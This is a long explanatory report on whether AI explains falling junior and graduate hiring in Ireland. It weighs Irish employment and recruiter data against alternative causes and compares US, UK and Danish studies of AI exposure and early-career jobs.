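The gap between the age groups also partly reflects workers moving into the older group when they turn 30. Suppose ICT in early 2023 had equal numbers of workers at each age from 22 to 29. Three years later, those who had been 27, 28 and 29, or 37.5% of the total, would be in the older group. The index for the under-30s would then fall to 62.5 if as many under-30s joined the sector as left it. The exact match with the actual index is a coincidence, but the example shows that a fall of that size doesn't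 require layoffs. It could happen just because too few graduates joined to replace colleagues who turned 30.

Workers who age out of the younger group join the older one. On these assumptions, this would have increased the number of workers over 30 by about 10%, which is more than the rise in the Department's chart. The figures are therefore consistent with a sector that kept most of its staff and took on few new ones, and they don't show that technology firms hired experienced people in place of juniors. The Department similarly wrote that AI-related adjustment had come mainly "through changes in hiring and entry", and reasoned that pausing recruitment is easier than paying for redundancies. Fortune, which published Munis's article, instead claimed in its headline that young workers were "losing their jobs".

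### Why the fall is hard to pin on AI

The comparison starts in early 2023, at the end of what a Department of Finance press release (2026) calls an "exceptionally strong post-pandemic expansion" in employment. LinkedIn's Irish hiring rate had already fallen by more than a third in the year to February 2023, and ChatGPT had been available for only the last three months of that period. A technology company that recruited two large graduate classes in 2021 and 2022, then two small ones, would have far fewer employees under 30 by 2025 even if it had never used AI. Hrynczuk's chart begins in 2023, so it can't show whether the sector employs unusually few young people now or employed unusually many then.

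The Department also measures what AI could do rather than how firms have used it. It said it did not know how widely Irish employers were using AI, and that use might so far be largely limited to big multinational technology firms. The Irish Times reports that just over half of large enterprises used AI in 2024, compared with 12% of small ones. Uneven adoption could explain why ICT stands out from other exposed sectors, because AI can only reduce a firm's need for junior staff if the firm uses it. But ICT is also where one would expect the largest correction after the pandemic, so both explanations predict a fall in that sector.

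Comparing sectors over a longer period, and young and older people within the same occupation, would help separate the possible causes. Until someone does this for Ireland, the design supports only the claim that employment among young people fell in one highly exposed sector and held up in most others. According to Gizmodo, the Department thought a combination of AI and the graduate recruitment cycle was a more likely explanation than AI alone, and Hrynczuk ends by calling the results "early signals, not final conclusions".

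The figures may soon become even harder to interpret because fewer students are choosing ICT degrees. Hrynczuk reports that 3,265 applicants made an ICT degree their first choice in 2026, down from 4,067 in 2023, even though total applications rose. Those students are mostly still in college, so this drop can't explain the fall so far in the number of young people working in ICT. But from about 2027 that number could keep falling because fewer young people have trained for the work.

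### Have older workers suffered just as much?

By contrast, The Irish Times' *Public and private sector action required to deal with AI impact* (2026) reported on 1 December that a conference on the future of work had heard that, on the data, mature and young workers had suffered "in roughly equal measure". The newspaper attributes a narrower claim to one of the speakers, Barbara Gerstenberger, who heads the working life unit at Eurofound, the EU's agency on living and working conditions. Gerstenberger said that hiring patterns have changed in the sectors that have made most effective use of AI.

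Irish unemployment figures give the "equal measure" view some support. The overall rate rose from 4.5% to 5.3% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and The Irish Times' *Unemployment rate hits four-year high in latest CSO Labour Force Survey* (2025) attributes the increase to two age groups, 15 to 24 and 35 to 44. Youth unemployment rose by 2.6 percentage points, more than three times the overall increase of 0.8. Relative to their starting levels, though, the youth rate rose by 23% and the overall rate by 18%, which one could fairly call roughly equal.

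The Department's results for ICT point the other way, but they don't contradict this, because unemployment and employment in a sector can move differently. A thirty-eight-year-old engineer who loses a job at a technology company and looks for another is counted as unemployed. A graduate who never gets a first job there may work in a shop or start a master's degree instead, and won't necessarily appear in the unemployment figures. A graduate who emigrates leaves the survey altogether. Young people can therefore lose access to technology jobs without youth unemployment rising much, and comparing unemployment by age would miss most of that loss.

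Gerstenberger's remark fits the Department's findings fairly well, since both concern hiring in particular sectors. The same problem remains, because the sectors that use AI most effectively probably include the technology firms that had recruited most heavily a few years earlier.

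## Is AI the reason employers in Ireland hire fewer juniors?

AI is probably one of several reasons, and the case for it is strongest in software, accountancy and law. It is hard to estimate how much of the fall in junior hiring AI explains, because most of the other possible causes would also reduce openings for juniors in particular.

### How AI could cut junior hiring

AI could reduce junior hiring most directly by doing the routine work that employers used to give to juniors. In July 2025 the recruitment firm Morgan McKinley reported "notable reductions" in graduate hiring in accountancy and finance. HRHQ's *AI disrupts graduate hiring in finance and accountancy* lists accounts payable, credit control and payroll among the tasks that firms were automating. Law firms may be doing the same. In The Irish Times' *Why are young people struggling to find work* (2026), Neil McDonnell, who heads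 Isme, a lobby group for small and medium-sized businesses, says senior lawyers now use AI products instead of graduate entrants. He also says clients have started asking for lower fees because of AI. A firm that still gives the work to trainees may therefore struggle to bill for it.

AI can also reduce hiring without taking over anyone's job, by letting experienced staff produce more. Suppose a firm has 100 analysts, of whom 15 leave each year, and normally hires 15 replacements. If AI lets each analyst do 2.5% more and the workload stays the same, the firm needs between 97 and 98 people and hires only 12 or 13. That is a fall of about 16%, as much as in the Labour Market Pulse, from a productivity gain that managers might barely notice. If productivity then stops rising, hiring returns almost to its old level the next year. A 2.5% fall in the workload would have had almost the same effect.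 Lisa Simon, chief economist at Revelio Labs, believes something like this is happening. In The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026), she says that people can do a little more with less, so companies "have got away with not hiring at the usual rate".

Finally, a firm may decide not to take on a trainee now because it expects AI to handle the trainee's work in, say, two years. But executives in the US and Europe seem to expect only a small effect. In a poll cited by The Irish Times, they predicted that AI would reduce headcount by 0.7% over three years. With the staff turnover in the example above, that would lower hiring by less than 2% a year on average, though by more in jobs more exposed to AI. Spending on AI can also reduce recruitment, even if AI never does any of the work. The software company Atlassian said in March 2026 that cutting 1,600 roles would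 "self-fund further investment in AI".

### What each explanation would lead one to expect

Economists and employers have several other explanations for the fall in junior hiring. Each would leave a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | Occupations with the largest falls | Juniors compared with experienced staff | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does routine junior work | Software, accounts, legal work | Juniors fall much further | Grows as the tools improve |
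| AI raises experienced staff's output | The same, where workloads are flat | Both fall, juniors probably further | Follows adoption |
| Employers wait to see what AI can do | Exposed jobs, even in firms that barely use AI | Juniors fall further | Comes before adoption |
| Weak economy, interest rates, uncertainty | Most occupations | Juniors fall somewhat further | Follows the economy |
| Correction after overhiring | Technology | Juniors fall further if firms freeze recruitment | Starts in 2022, then fades |
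| Cuts decided at foreign headquarters | Jobs in a few multinationals | All levels fall | Sudden, after global announcements |
| Wage and operating costs | Shops, hotels and restaurants | The lowest-paid fall furthest | Follows rises in the minimum wage |
| Staff staying put | Most occupations | All levels fall | Hiring falls while employment holds up |

Juniors do worse than everyone else in six of the eight rows, so the gap between 16.2% and 10.8% in the Pulse isn't by itself evidence that AI is reducing junior hiring. The occupations and the timing are more informative.

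**Weak demand and uncertainty.** Jack Kennedy, senior economist at the jobs site Indeed, told The Irish Times it would be "too simple to put this down to AI alone". He says the Irish market has cooled since the post-pandemic boom, and that young people are affected first when employers become cautious. His explanation is consistent with the whole-market figures for September, when entry-level hiring fell only slightly more than hiring overall. High interest rates could better explain the early slowdown than the recent one, because the European Central Bank raised rates steeply in 2022 and 2023 but had halved its deposit rate by mid-2025. Uncertainty fits 2026 quite well, since the Pulse's 16.2% comes from a spring in which employers faced an energy shock and a conflict in the Middle East.

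A general slowdown doesn't explain why some graduate jobs are increasing. Trayc Keevans, a director at Morgan McKinley, says in the same article that finance, professional services and big technology companies have reduced their graduate intakes, while opportunities have grown in engineering, construction, infrastructure, life sciences and sustainability. She calls this "a redistribution of graduate opportunities". But in *Canaries in the coal mine?* (2026), from the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ, a pharmacology graduate says that the pharmaceutical industry "is not really taking on graduates" and blames Donald Trump and AI.

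Dermot O'Leary, chief economist at the stockbroker Goodbody, suggests in RTÉ's *Big fears in Big Tech sector over Artificial Intelligence job losses* (2026) that ICT firms could be reversing their pandemic hiring. Employment in the sector rose from around 130,000 at the start of the pandemic to nearly 190,000 in late 2024, RTÉ reports. It then fell by 20,300, or 10.7%, in the year to the first quarter of 2026. O'Leary points out that the sector still employs a third more people than before Covid.

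Overstaffing is clearly the right explanation for some companies. Meta had 3,000 staff in Ireland four years ago and 1,800 before its latest cuts, so most of the decline came before its 2026 redundancies. The explanation fits the whole sector less well, because employment peaked so late. Hrynczuk's index and the CSO's figures together imply that ICT employment grew by about 10% between early 2023 and early 2025, after the first wave of technology layoffs. Over roughly the same period, the number of workers aged 30 to 59 rose by 12%. People turning 30 would account for only about seven of those 12 points if the young workers' ages were spread evenly. Technology firms therefore seem to have added experienced staff while employing fewer young people, which is not what one would expect if they simply had too many staff.

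**Decisions at headquarters.** In May 2026 Meta told about 350 staff in Ireland, nearly 20% of its workforce there, that they might lose their jobs, compared with a 10% cut worldwide. Amazon's two rounds of global cuts, in October 2025 and January 2026, put 450 Irish roles at risk, and Oracle's put another 150 at risk. These numbers, all from RTÉ, are small beside the 20,300 jobs the sector lost. Amazon's 450 would be about 2% of that loss, and the Oracle and Meta cuts came too late to affect it. Most of the loss must have come from contractors, less prominent firms and posts that employers left unfilled.

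According to Kitson, job losses at IDA's client companies in 2025 were just over 4% of their total employment, the lowest rate in ten years. So headquarters were not cutting an unusually large number of Irish jobs before 2026. But they could still have stopped recruiting, and a company planning redundancies is unlikely to hire many graduates. AI could also be the reason for a decision made in California. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said in January that one very talented person could now do projects that used to need big teams.

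**Wages and other costs.** McDonnell argues that the minimum wage has been catching up with graduate pay, which makes untrained recruits expensive. He describes hotels with automatic check-in and shops that no longer open on Sundays. Hiring cuts caused by such costs could look like an effect of AI in the data, because the Department of Finance counts retail as high-risk and LinkedIn probably counts many hotel jobs as augmented. But these costs can hardly explain the pullback in junior software engineering, where starting pay is well above the minimum wage.

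**Low turnover**, which IDA blamed for the 2023 slump, leaves few posts to fill, including the junior ones that open when a firm promotes someone. It is a less convincing explanation for 2026. ThinkBusiness' *Irish professionals seeking work surge 51%* (2026) reports that in the third quarter Morgan McKinley registered 51% more jobseekers than a year earlier, while professional openings fell 4.8%. Many of those jobseekers still had permanent jobs and were evidently willing to leave them but couldn't find new ones, so low turnover is probably more a result of weak hiring than its cause.

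### How well AI fits the Irish figures

AI would explain which occupations are hiring fewer juniors better than it would explain when the decline began. The Pulse found signs of a sharper junior pullback in software engineering and data analysis. In Britain, the steepest entry-level fall was among accountants, which is hard to blame on overhiring by technology companies. Juniors in these jobs do a lot of routine work with text, code and numbers. However, the number of young people working in Irish ICT was already falling steeply between 2023 and 2025, when generative AI was fairly new and perhaps little used outside the big multinationals. AI could have caused much of that early drop only if firms cut junior hiring because of what they expected AI to do.

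Job advertisements from 2026 are also ambiguous. Kitson (2026), in *AI hiring demand rises as tech jobs market cools*, reports figures from the consultancy Accenture showing that technology postings in Ireland fell 7.2% in the first half of the year. Postings fell 14.1% in engineering and DevOps (building and running software), 12.9% in cloud computing and 4.6% in data analytics. If AI were replacing routine analysis on a large scale, analytics postings would probably have fallen more than cloud computing postings. But these figures cover every level of seniority, so the total would not change if a firm advertised for an experienced analyst instead of a junior one.

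Accenture did find that employers want people who are already trained. Of the postings that specified a level of experience, 52% asked for three to five years, while only 17% of the available workers had that much. Because 48% of postings didn't specify a level, only about 27% of all postings asked for three to five years. Employers' preference for trained people could be explained by AI doing trainees' work, but also by having little money for training, or by staff working from home and having trouble teaching newcomers. Kate English, chief economist at Deloitte Ireland, told The Irish Times that home working is one proposed explanation for graduate unemployment, and Kitson reports that nearly 15% of Irish technology postings were for fully remote jobs.

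There is even less evidence that firms are waiting to see what AI can do. Temporary and contract hiring has grown, and an employer might hire this way for a post it expects to automate. The Irish Times' *Ireland is not experiencing a downturn, we are told* takes the growth as a sign that employers are unsure about the economy. Both explanations are plausible, and an employer worried about both AI and the economy would also hire this way.

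### What employers and recruiters report

The figure that journalists quote most often comes from the hiring platform IrishJobs, which surveyed 502 employers and 987 workers in March and April 2026 and found that 47% of employers had reduced the number of entry-level roles. IrishJobs' *Ireland's Job Market 2026* (2026) lists this figure under the heading "National Living Wage impact", just below the 51% who had cut their headcount plans for the middle of the year because of the wage increase. It doesn't mention AI under that heading.

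IrishJobs reported the 47% result under the minimum wage, but the press release and news coverage linked it to AI. The release, as printed by Irish Tech News (2026), said the 47% had made their reductions "against a backdrop of rising labour costs and increased AI adoption". The headline of RTÉ's *Almost half of employers reduce entry and graduate level roles* (2026) ended with "amid rise of AI" and left out wages. The Irish Times column *Will the AI 'jobs apocalypse' cloud have a silver lining?* (2026) mentioned costs but concluded that companies' real responses to the AI revolution were starting to appear in the data.

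IrishJobs published the percentage without the wording of the question, so it is unclear whether employers gave wages as their reason or whether the company grouped two answers together. The 47% is also a share of employers, not jobs, so a firm that went from 40 trainees to 39 counts the same as one that cancelled its whole programme. With 502 respondents, sampling error alone is about four percentage points either way, and how the respondents were chosen could matter more. In the same survey, 56% of employers in IT and telecoms said they had increased hiring in the previous six months, while the CSO recorded a loss of more than a tenth of ICT jobs in a year. Both can be true if many small firms are growing while a few large ones shrink, but then a count of employers is a poor guide to how many openings graduates have.

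At the other extreme, only 3.6% of firms told the agency FRS Recruitment that they had used AI to replace a role, according to ThinkBusiness' *Only a fraction of Irish firms use AI as excuse* (2026). FRS concluded that AI was so far mostly automating tasks, not entire roles, though 45% of employees expected AI to harm or replace their current role. The 3.6% figure is reassuring about existing jobs but is weak evidence about junior hiring. The firm in the earlier example, which hired 12 or 13 analysts instead of 15, could truthfully answer that it had replaced nobody. A small share of firms can also account for a large share of graduate jobs. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) would count as only four firms in any survey, but the Irish Times reports that they "are said to have" reduced their annual graduate intake by at least 20%.

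Morgan McKinley has blamed AI more directly than the other recruiters. In its review of the last quarter of 2025, Morgan McKinley (2026) wrote that AI adoption was "moderating the demand for junior and generalist roles", particularly in technology and in accounting and finance. Keevans told the Western People (*AI reshaping Ireland's labour market, narrowing graduate hiring*) that AI was changing "who gets hired and at what level" more than it was removing roles outright. The firm's vacancy count for that quarter was down only 1.9% on the year, which could mean that there were fewer junior vacancies and more senior ones. But vacancy counts can't confirm the recruiters' judgement that AI is the cause.

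Other organisations are less worried. Fergal O'Brien of the business group Ibec told RTÉ in May that most of its members still planned to hire more workers and more graduates in 2026. In September the new chief executive of the CIPD, the professional body for human resources, said that people were overstating the number of entry-level jobs lost to AI, according to The Irish Times' *Number of entry-level jobs being lost to AI overstated* (2026). The newspaper added that the effect on hiring young workers was still causing difficulties. The CIPD's own survey of more than 2,000 UK employers in late 2025 was more pessimistic, but it covered expectations rather than losses so far. One in six employers expected AI to shrink their headcount, and the institute warned that junior roles stood to be most affected.

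### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Employers have a reason to blame AI for redundancies, because a listed company that does so sounds efficient, whereas one that blames poor sales sounds badly run. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, told The Irish Times that he had seen no compelling evidence that companies citing AI were automating much work, and that many had announced cuts to "impress" investors. But fewer than half of the past year's announcements that cited AI raised the share price the next day. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has acknowledged "AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, though he thinks AI has displaced some people too.

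Employers and business groups can also have reasons to play down AI. Isme campaigns on business costs, so one would expect it to emphasise the minimum wage. An employer that wants to avoid trouble with its staff may prefer to talk about the economy rather than software.

Even a candid manager may not know whether AI has reduced the firm's graduate hiring, because that means estimating how many graduates the firm would have hired without it. Firms also have to announce redundancies, but they don't have to explain why they never created a job. So Simon can dismiss the big layoff announcements as not "really that credible" and still think AI is helping companies to hire less.

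The causes also affect one another. If graduate pay rises, software that does part of a graduate's work becomes better value, so a firm might cut its intake because of wages and AI together when neither alone would have led it to. McDonnell, who blames AI for the fall in legal graduate recruitment, calls it "a cost-driven process". Asking such a firm for its main reason makes it choose one cause when it acted on both.

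Recruiters' reports are useful because recruiters see many employers at once, but they see only part of the market and have services to sell. Agencies generally charge a percentage of salary, so an experienced hire earns them more than a graduate, and the largest graduate employers recruit directly at universities. IrishJobs uses its survey to advertise itself, reporting that 41% of its users found hiring had become easier, against 20% of other employers. Keevans warned RTÉ in 2025 that firms cutting their graduate intake would run short of middle managers later, as they did four to five years after the 2008 crash. The warning is sensible, but a recruitment firm would also benefit if employers followed it.

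## What have studies in other countries found about AI and junior jobs?

In Britain, LinkedIn and the AI & the Future of Work Unit studied junior hiring using the same kind of data as the Pulse, and their results look similar to Ireland's. In the year to April 2026, entry-level hiring fell about as much as overall hiring, which was down 14%, and hiring fell in most entry-level occupations. They call the pattern of falls "consistent with AI having an impact" but warn against treating it as causal evidence.

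The argument that AI is behind the fall in hiring rests on which occupations are affected. Entry-level hiring fell furthest for accountants, graphic designers and software engineers, but it also fell 24% for product managers, 15% for data analysts and 14% for legal assistants. Most of these jobs consist largely of processing or producing information, which AI tools have become visibly better at in the past two years. Hiring rose 25% for retail assistants and 17% for sales development representatives, who look for new customers. Sales development representatives and data analysts both work mainly in technology and professional services, so a slump in those sectors can't explain why hiring rose for one and fell for the other. AI could explain the difference, but so could a shortage of revenue, because a firm that needs customers may go on hiring people to find them.

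It is less clear whether the falls are specific to juniors. According to the key messages of the UK government's brief, hiring in the roles where AI has improved is down at every level. Near the end, the partners write that these occupations are not among the weakest when all levels are combined, and that the weakness "is specific to the junior tier". These statements are hard to reconcile, but both can be true if experienced hiring in these roles also fell, though by less than in most others. Readers who see only the key messages will probably conclude that juniors fared the same as everyone else.

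The breakdown by type of work doesn't fully support either version. In engineering, entry-level hiring fell 19% and senior hiring 10%. In finance, hiring fell at about the same rate at all levels. In legal work, where one would expect AI to hurt trainees most, senior hiring fell 20% and entry-level hiring only 12%. The engineering gap supports the Irish finding on junior software engineers more than the key messages do. There is almost no support for the Irish finding on data analysts, since British entry-level hiring for them fell by only one point more than the whole market.

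The engineering gap also opened only in early 2026. If technology firms had caused it by correcting their pandemic overhiring, it should have appeared in 2022 or 2023, so AI explains the timing better. But the gap is just a few months old and may close again.

British employers in technology, finance and professional services can also be choosy because they find it easier to fill posts than before the pandemic. On LinkedIn's index of hiring difficulty, where 1 is the pre-pandemic level, these sectors stand at 0.65 to 0.70, while construction, retail and hospitality are near or above 1. The difference dates from 2022. An accountancy firm with many applicants can insist on experience whether or not it uses AI. To separate the effect of AI from that of easier hiring, researchers need to estimate what would have happened to junior jobs without AI.

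### Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs

Most researchers base that estimate on a comparison group of jobs or firms that AI should have affected less. They measure how much each group changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and treat the difference between the two changes as a possible effect of AI. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, and most disputes about these studies are over whether they would have.

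The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), comes from Stanford University and has the same title as the RTÉ article quoted earlier. It uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The study ranks occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to language models, using ratings produced with GPT-4, and divides them into fifths.

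In the August 2026 revision, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen about 11% since November 2022, while the number in the other three fifths had grown about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. That shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The researchers also found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment across all ages grew about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% in the whole sample.

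The shortfall can overstate the number of jobs lost. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and goes into care work instead, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the comparison group. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by just 1.9%, so some of the 19% shortfall may well reflect young people who took other jobs.

The gap came from hiring rather than departures. The share of young workers leaving their jobs also fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones. The pattern in Irish ICT is similar, with too few young people joining to replace those who turned 30.

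The Stanford researchers also split occupations by how people use AI in them, using data that the AI company Anthropic publishes on conversations with its Claude models. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to the model. It was flat or rising where people mostly use the model to help with their own work, although this second pattern is less clear in Anthropic's more recent data. These results need not contradict the Pulse, which found a steep fall in "augmented" occupations. LinkedIn assigns that label from lists of skills, whereas the Stanford split depends on what Claude's users do, so an occupation can be labelled "augmented" even if people mainly use AI to automate its tasks.

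One month later, Fairlie and Wu (2026) reported what looks like the opposite result in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They examined unemployment among recent American graduates in June, July and August 2026, using the Current Population Survey, the US counterpart of Ireland's Labour Force Survey. They expected that if AI was keeping graduates out of work, the effect would show in the summer, when a new class starts looking for jobs. Unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people who have no degree. The conclusion was the same when they also counted people who want a job but aren't looking for one.

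The two results are compatible because Fairlie and Wu studied graduates as a whole and measured unemployment, which doesn't count a graduate who settles for a job in a shop. Their finding is still evidence against the idea that AI has already left many American graduates without any work.

### Two different figures of 16%

Until August, people quoted the Stanford paper's figure as 16%, which comes from the November 2025 version. It is close to the Pulse's 16.2% only by coincidence. The American figure is a fall over nearly three years in jobs held by 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations. It is measured relative to less exposed occupations, after removing shocks that hit a whole firm. The Irish figure is a one-year fall in new hires into junior posts, whatever the person's age, in occupations LinkedIn calls augmented, with no comparison group.

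A fall in hiring takes years to produce an equal fall in jobs. The firm in the earlier example has 100 junior analysts and normally hires 30 a year. If 30% of its juniors leave or move up each year and it permanently cuts hiring by 16.2%, it will have 95 juniors after one year and 89 after three. To lose 16% of its junior jobs in three years, it would have to hire about a quarter fewer people than normal each year. If staff turnover is similar in both countries, the American 16% fall in jobs therefore implies a larger fall in hiring than the Irish 16.2%.

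Hrynczuk's figures from the Department of Finance are a better Irish match for the Stanford measure. After two years, high-risk sectors had between 9% and 11% fewer workers aged 15 to 29 than they would have had if they had kept pace with low-risk or medium-risk sectors. The gap grew by about five points a year, roughly the American pace. This estimate is much less reliable, though, because it comes from a household survey and classifies risk by sector rather than by occupation.

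Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they replaced the 16% because the newer measure requires no modelling choices. In *No Widespread Displacement*, their summary of the revision, they also acknowledge that after they improved their data processing, estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring still pointed in the same direction but became more sensitive to specification choices. Those estimates addressed the possibility that young people in exposed jobs happened to work for struggling firms. The 19% is simpler and easier to check, but it doesn't address that possibility.

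### What else could explain the American gap?

Jobs exposed to AI are mostly graduate office jobs, so anything else that harmed young office workers after 2022 will look like an effect of AI. The most serious alternative explanation is working from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Their data resemble the Pulse's more than the payroll records do, because they come largely from online CVs and measure the share of hires going to juniors.

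Lambert and Schindler first tested AI and home working separately. They compared occupations one standard deviation above and below the average in AI exposure, and found that by 2025 the junior share of new hires had fallen about five percentage points more in the more exposed occupations. They got about the same result for occupations suited to home working. When they put both into one model, the effect of home working remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They argue that remote work makes juniors harder to supervise and slower to learn, and therefore less attractive to hire. They also found that employers that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 went on to hire relatively fewer juniors.

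The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because they fall on nearly the same jobs. The rank correlation between AI exposure and suitability for home working was 0.77, so the answer depends heavily on the occupations where the two differ. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks, for example, do work that is fairly exposed to AI but hard to do from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young people grew more slowly in exposed jobs of this kind too. In their payroll data, allowing for remote work lowers the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations only from 18 to 15 percentage points. They also tried to copy Lambert and Schindler's method, and AI exposure still predicted a falling share of juniors among new hires. However, they defined juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used the position and the person's work history.

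The dispute is unresolved. Lambert and Schindler cover four countries and measure hiring, while the Stanford researchers use more reliable employment records, and their data run into 2026. Firms that adopted remote work also seem to have been more likely to adopt generative AI later, so it may not be possible to fully separate the effects of remote work and AI.

Adjusting for education shrinks the Stanford gap more than adjusting for remote work does. When the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap fell from 18 points to nine. When they allowed for education, remote work and interest rates together, it was eight points, and the margin of error included zero. This may mean that something other than AI hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is particularly good at what people learn from textbooks, so comparing only jobs with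 similar shares of graduates may remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the education adjustment as the ends of a range, which seems fair.

Frank, Sabet, Simon and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that the decline began too early for generative AI to be the cause. The Stanford data partly support this objection. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020, and have lost about 30 since. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. If the pandemic boom were only unwinding, the decline should have stopped at the old level, so the objection probably explains the earlier part of the decline but not the later part.

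Interest rates look weaker as an explanation. In February 2026, the Stanford researchers replied to critics who favoured it in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). They accepted that rates affect overall employment, but not that rates explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. Construction is very sensitive to interest rates and barely exposed to AI, so higher rates should have hurt the less-exposed comparison group more. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau analysis, gives rates a slightly larger role, attributing up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment to monetary policy.

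*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes the argument that a slowdown in hiring can also produce such a gap, without any employer singling out juniors. A warehouse worker may start at 18 and already have a job at 22, when a future accountant is just leaving college. If every employer hires less, the number of 22-year-old accountants falls first. According to Higher Ed Dive, a news site on American universities, the economists Rodgers and Kassens describe a "low-hire, low-fire" economy in which firms keep their staff and recruit few people. They still attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment at ages 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI-related skills. The Stanford researchers found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, which is evidence against the slowdown explanation.

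The payroll sample may also be unusual, because the ADP clients in it are larger than the average American employer and offer work that is more exposed to AI. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only two in the American Community Survey, a large national survey. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps were nearly the same, at 23 and 21 points. The two sources differ mostly in education, health and public administration, partly because the survey's weights changed. So the American evidence is strongest for the kind of work that multinationals do in Dublin, and the 19% is not a reliable estimate for all young workers.

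Tucker's analysis makes it unlikely that the whole pattern is peculiar to ADP. It uses administrative records to compare industries within states, and finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly through fewer hires. Oddly, hiring fell at once, when few employers were using generative AI. Either employers cut back because of what they expected AI to do, or something else reduced hiring at about the same time.

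### Do employers that adopt AI hire fewer juniors?

One way round these problems is to compare employers that use AI with employers that don't. The two main studies of this kind disagree.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025, revised May 2026) used LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements covering 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. They found these advertisements with a keyword search, then used a language model to judge whether each one described such a job. Only 3.7% of firms qualified, but these were large and employed about 16% of the workers.

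Junior employment at firms that adopted AI moved in parallel with junior employment at other firms from 2015 to 2022. From early 2023 it fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than at comparable firms, while senior employment showed no break. The result held in a stricter test that compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes anything that affects the whole firm, such as a bad year for sales. The fall came mostly from slower hiring and was larger in occupations more exposed to AI. Tasks that AI can do also became rarer in the adopters' advertisements for junior posts, which is harder to explain by the state of the economy.

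The main objection is that firms choose whether to adopt AI. A company that advertised for AI integrators in 2023 was probably reorganising in other ways too, and may have decided to employ fewer juniors before it decided anything about AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger also aligned firms by the date of their first integrator advertisement, and saw no difference in the two years before it and an 8% fall in junior employment two years after. This weakens the objection, though a firm can plan both changes together. The researchers find the early timing surprising, and suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected to automate soon. If those firms overestimated what they could automate, they may start hiring juniors again.

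For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in Denmark in late 2024. The 25,000 respondents came from 7,000 workplaces and worked in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, accountancy and law. The researchers linked the answers to official records of jobs, hours and pay up to December 2024. About 43% of the workplaces encouraged staff to use AI chatbots.

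Early-career employment fell in several of the exposed Danish occupations, much as in the US. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't, even where the employer also paid for a company chatbot and trained people to use it. Total hours didn't change either, and the researchers could rule out an effect above 2%. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some took on new ones, such as checking what the AI had written.

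Humlum and Vestergaard say their estimates are precise enough to rule out even modest changes. This is true for hours, but less so for junior jobs. Young workers made up about 8% of employment, and the estimates rule out a fall in that share of more than a third of a percentage point. A 9% fall in junior jobs, as in the American study, would lower the share by about two-thirds of a point, so Denmark clearly did not have a fall that large. But the study could have missed a fall of 3% or 4%. The researchers calculate that chatbots could explain at most 0.14 points of a decline of about 0.6 points, or somewhat less than a quarter.

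The Danish comparison also can't detect an effect that reaches all employers at once. If law firms without AI tools stop hiring trainees because they expect to buy such tools next year, and firms that already use AI cut hiring by the same amount, the comparison shows no difference between them. Economists call this the "missing intercept" problem, and it applies to the American study too. Humlum and Vestergaard think such spillovers were small, partly because nearly all workers without chatbots said that AI had not affected their pay. That is decent evidence about pay, but the survey only reached people with jobs, so it doesn't cover people whom nobody hired.

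### Why the results differ

| Study | Data end | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | More and less exposed occupations, ages 22–25 | Jobs held | 19% shortfall |
| Fairlie and Wu | August 2026 | Recent graduates and two other groups | Unemployment | No significant rise |
| Lambert and Schindler | 2025 | Occupations by AI exposure and home working | Junior share of hires | Little AI effect after allowing for home working |
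| Tucker | Mid-2025 | More and less exposed industries, ages 22–24 | Jobs held | 12% fall |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Early 2025 | Firms with and without AI integrator posts | Junior jobs held | 9% fall |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | Workplaces that do and don't encourage chatbots | Young workers' share of jobs | No difference |

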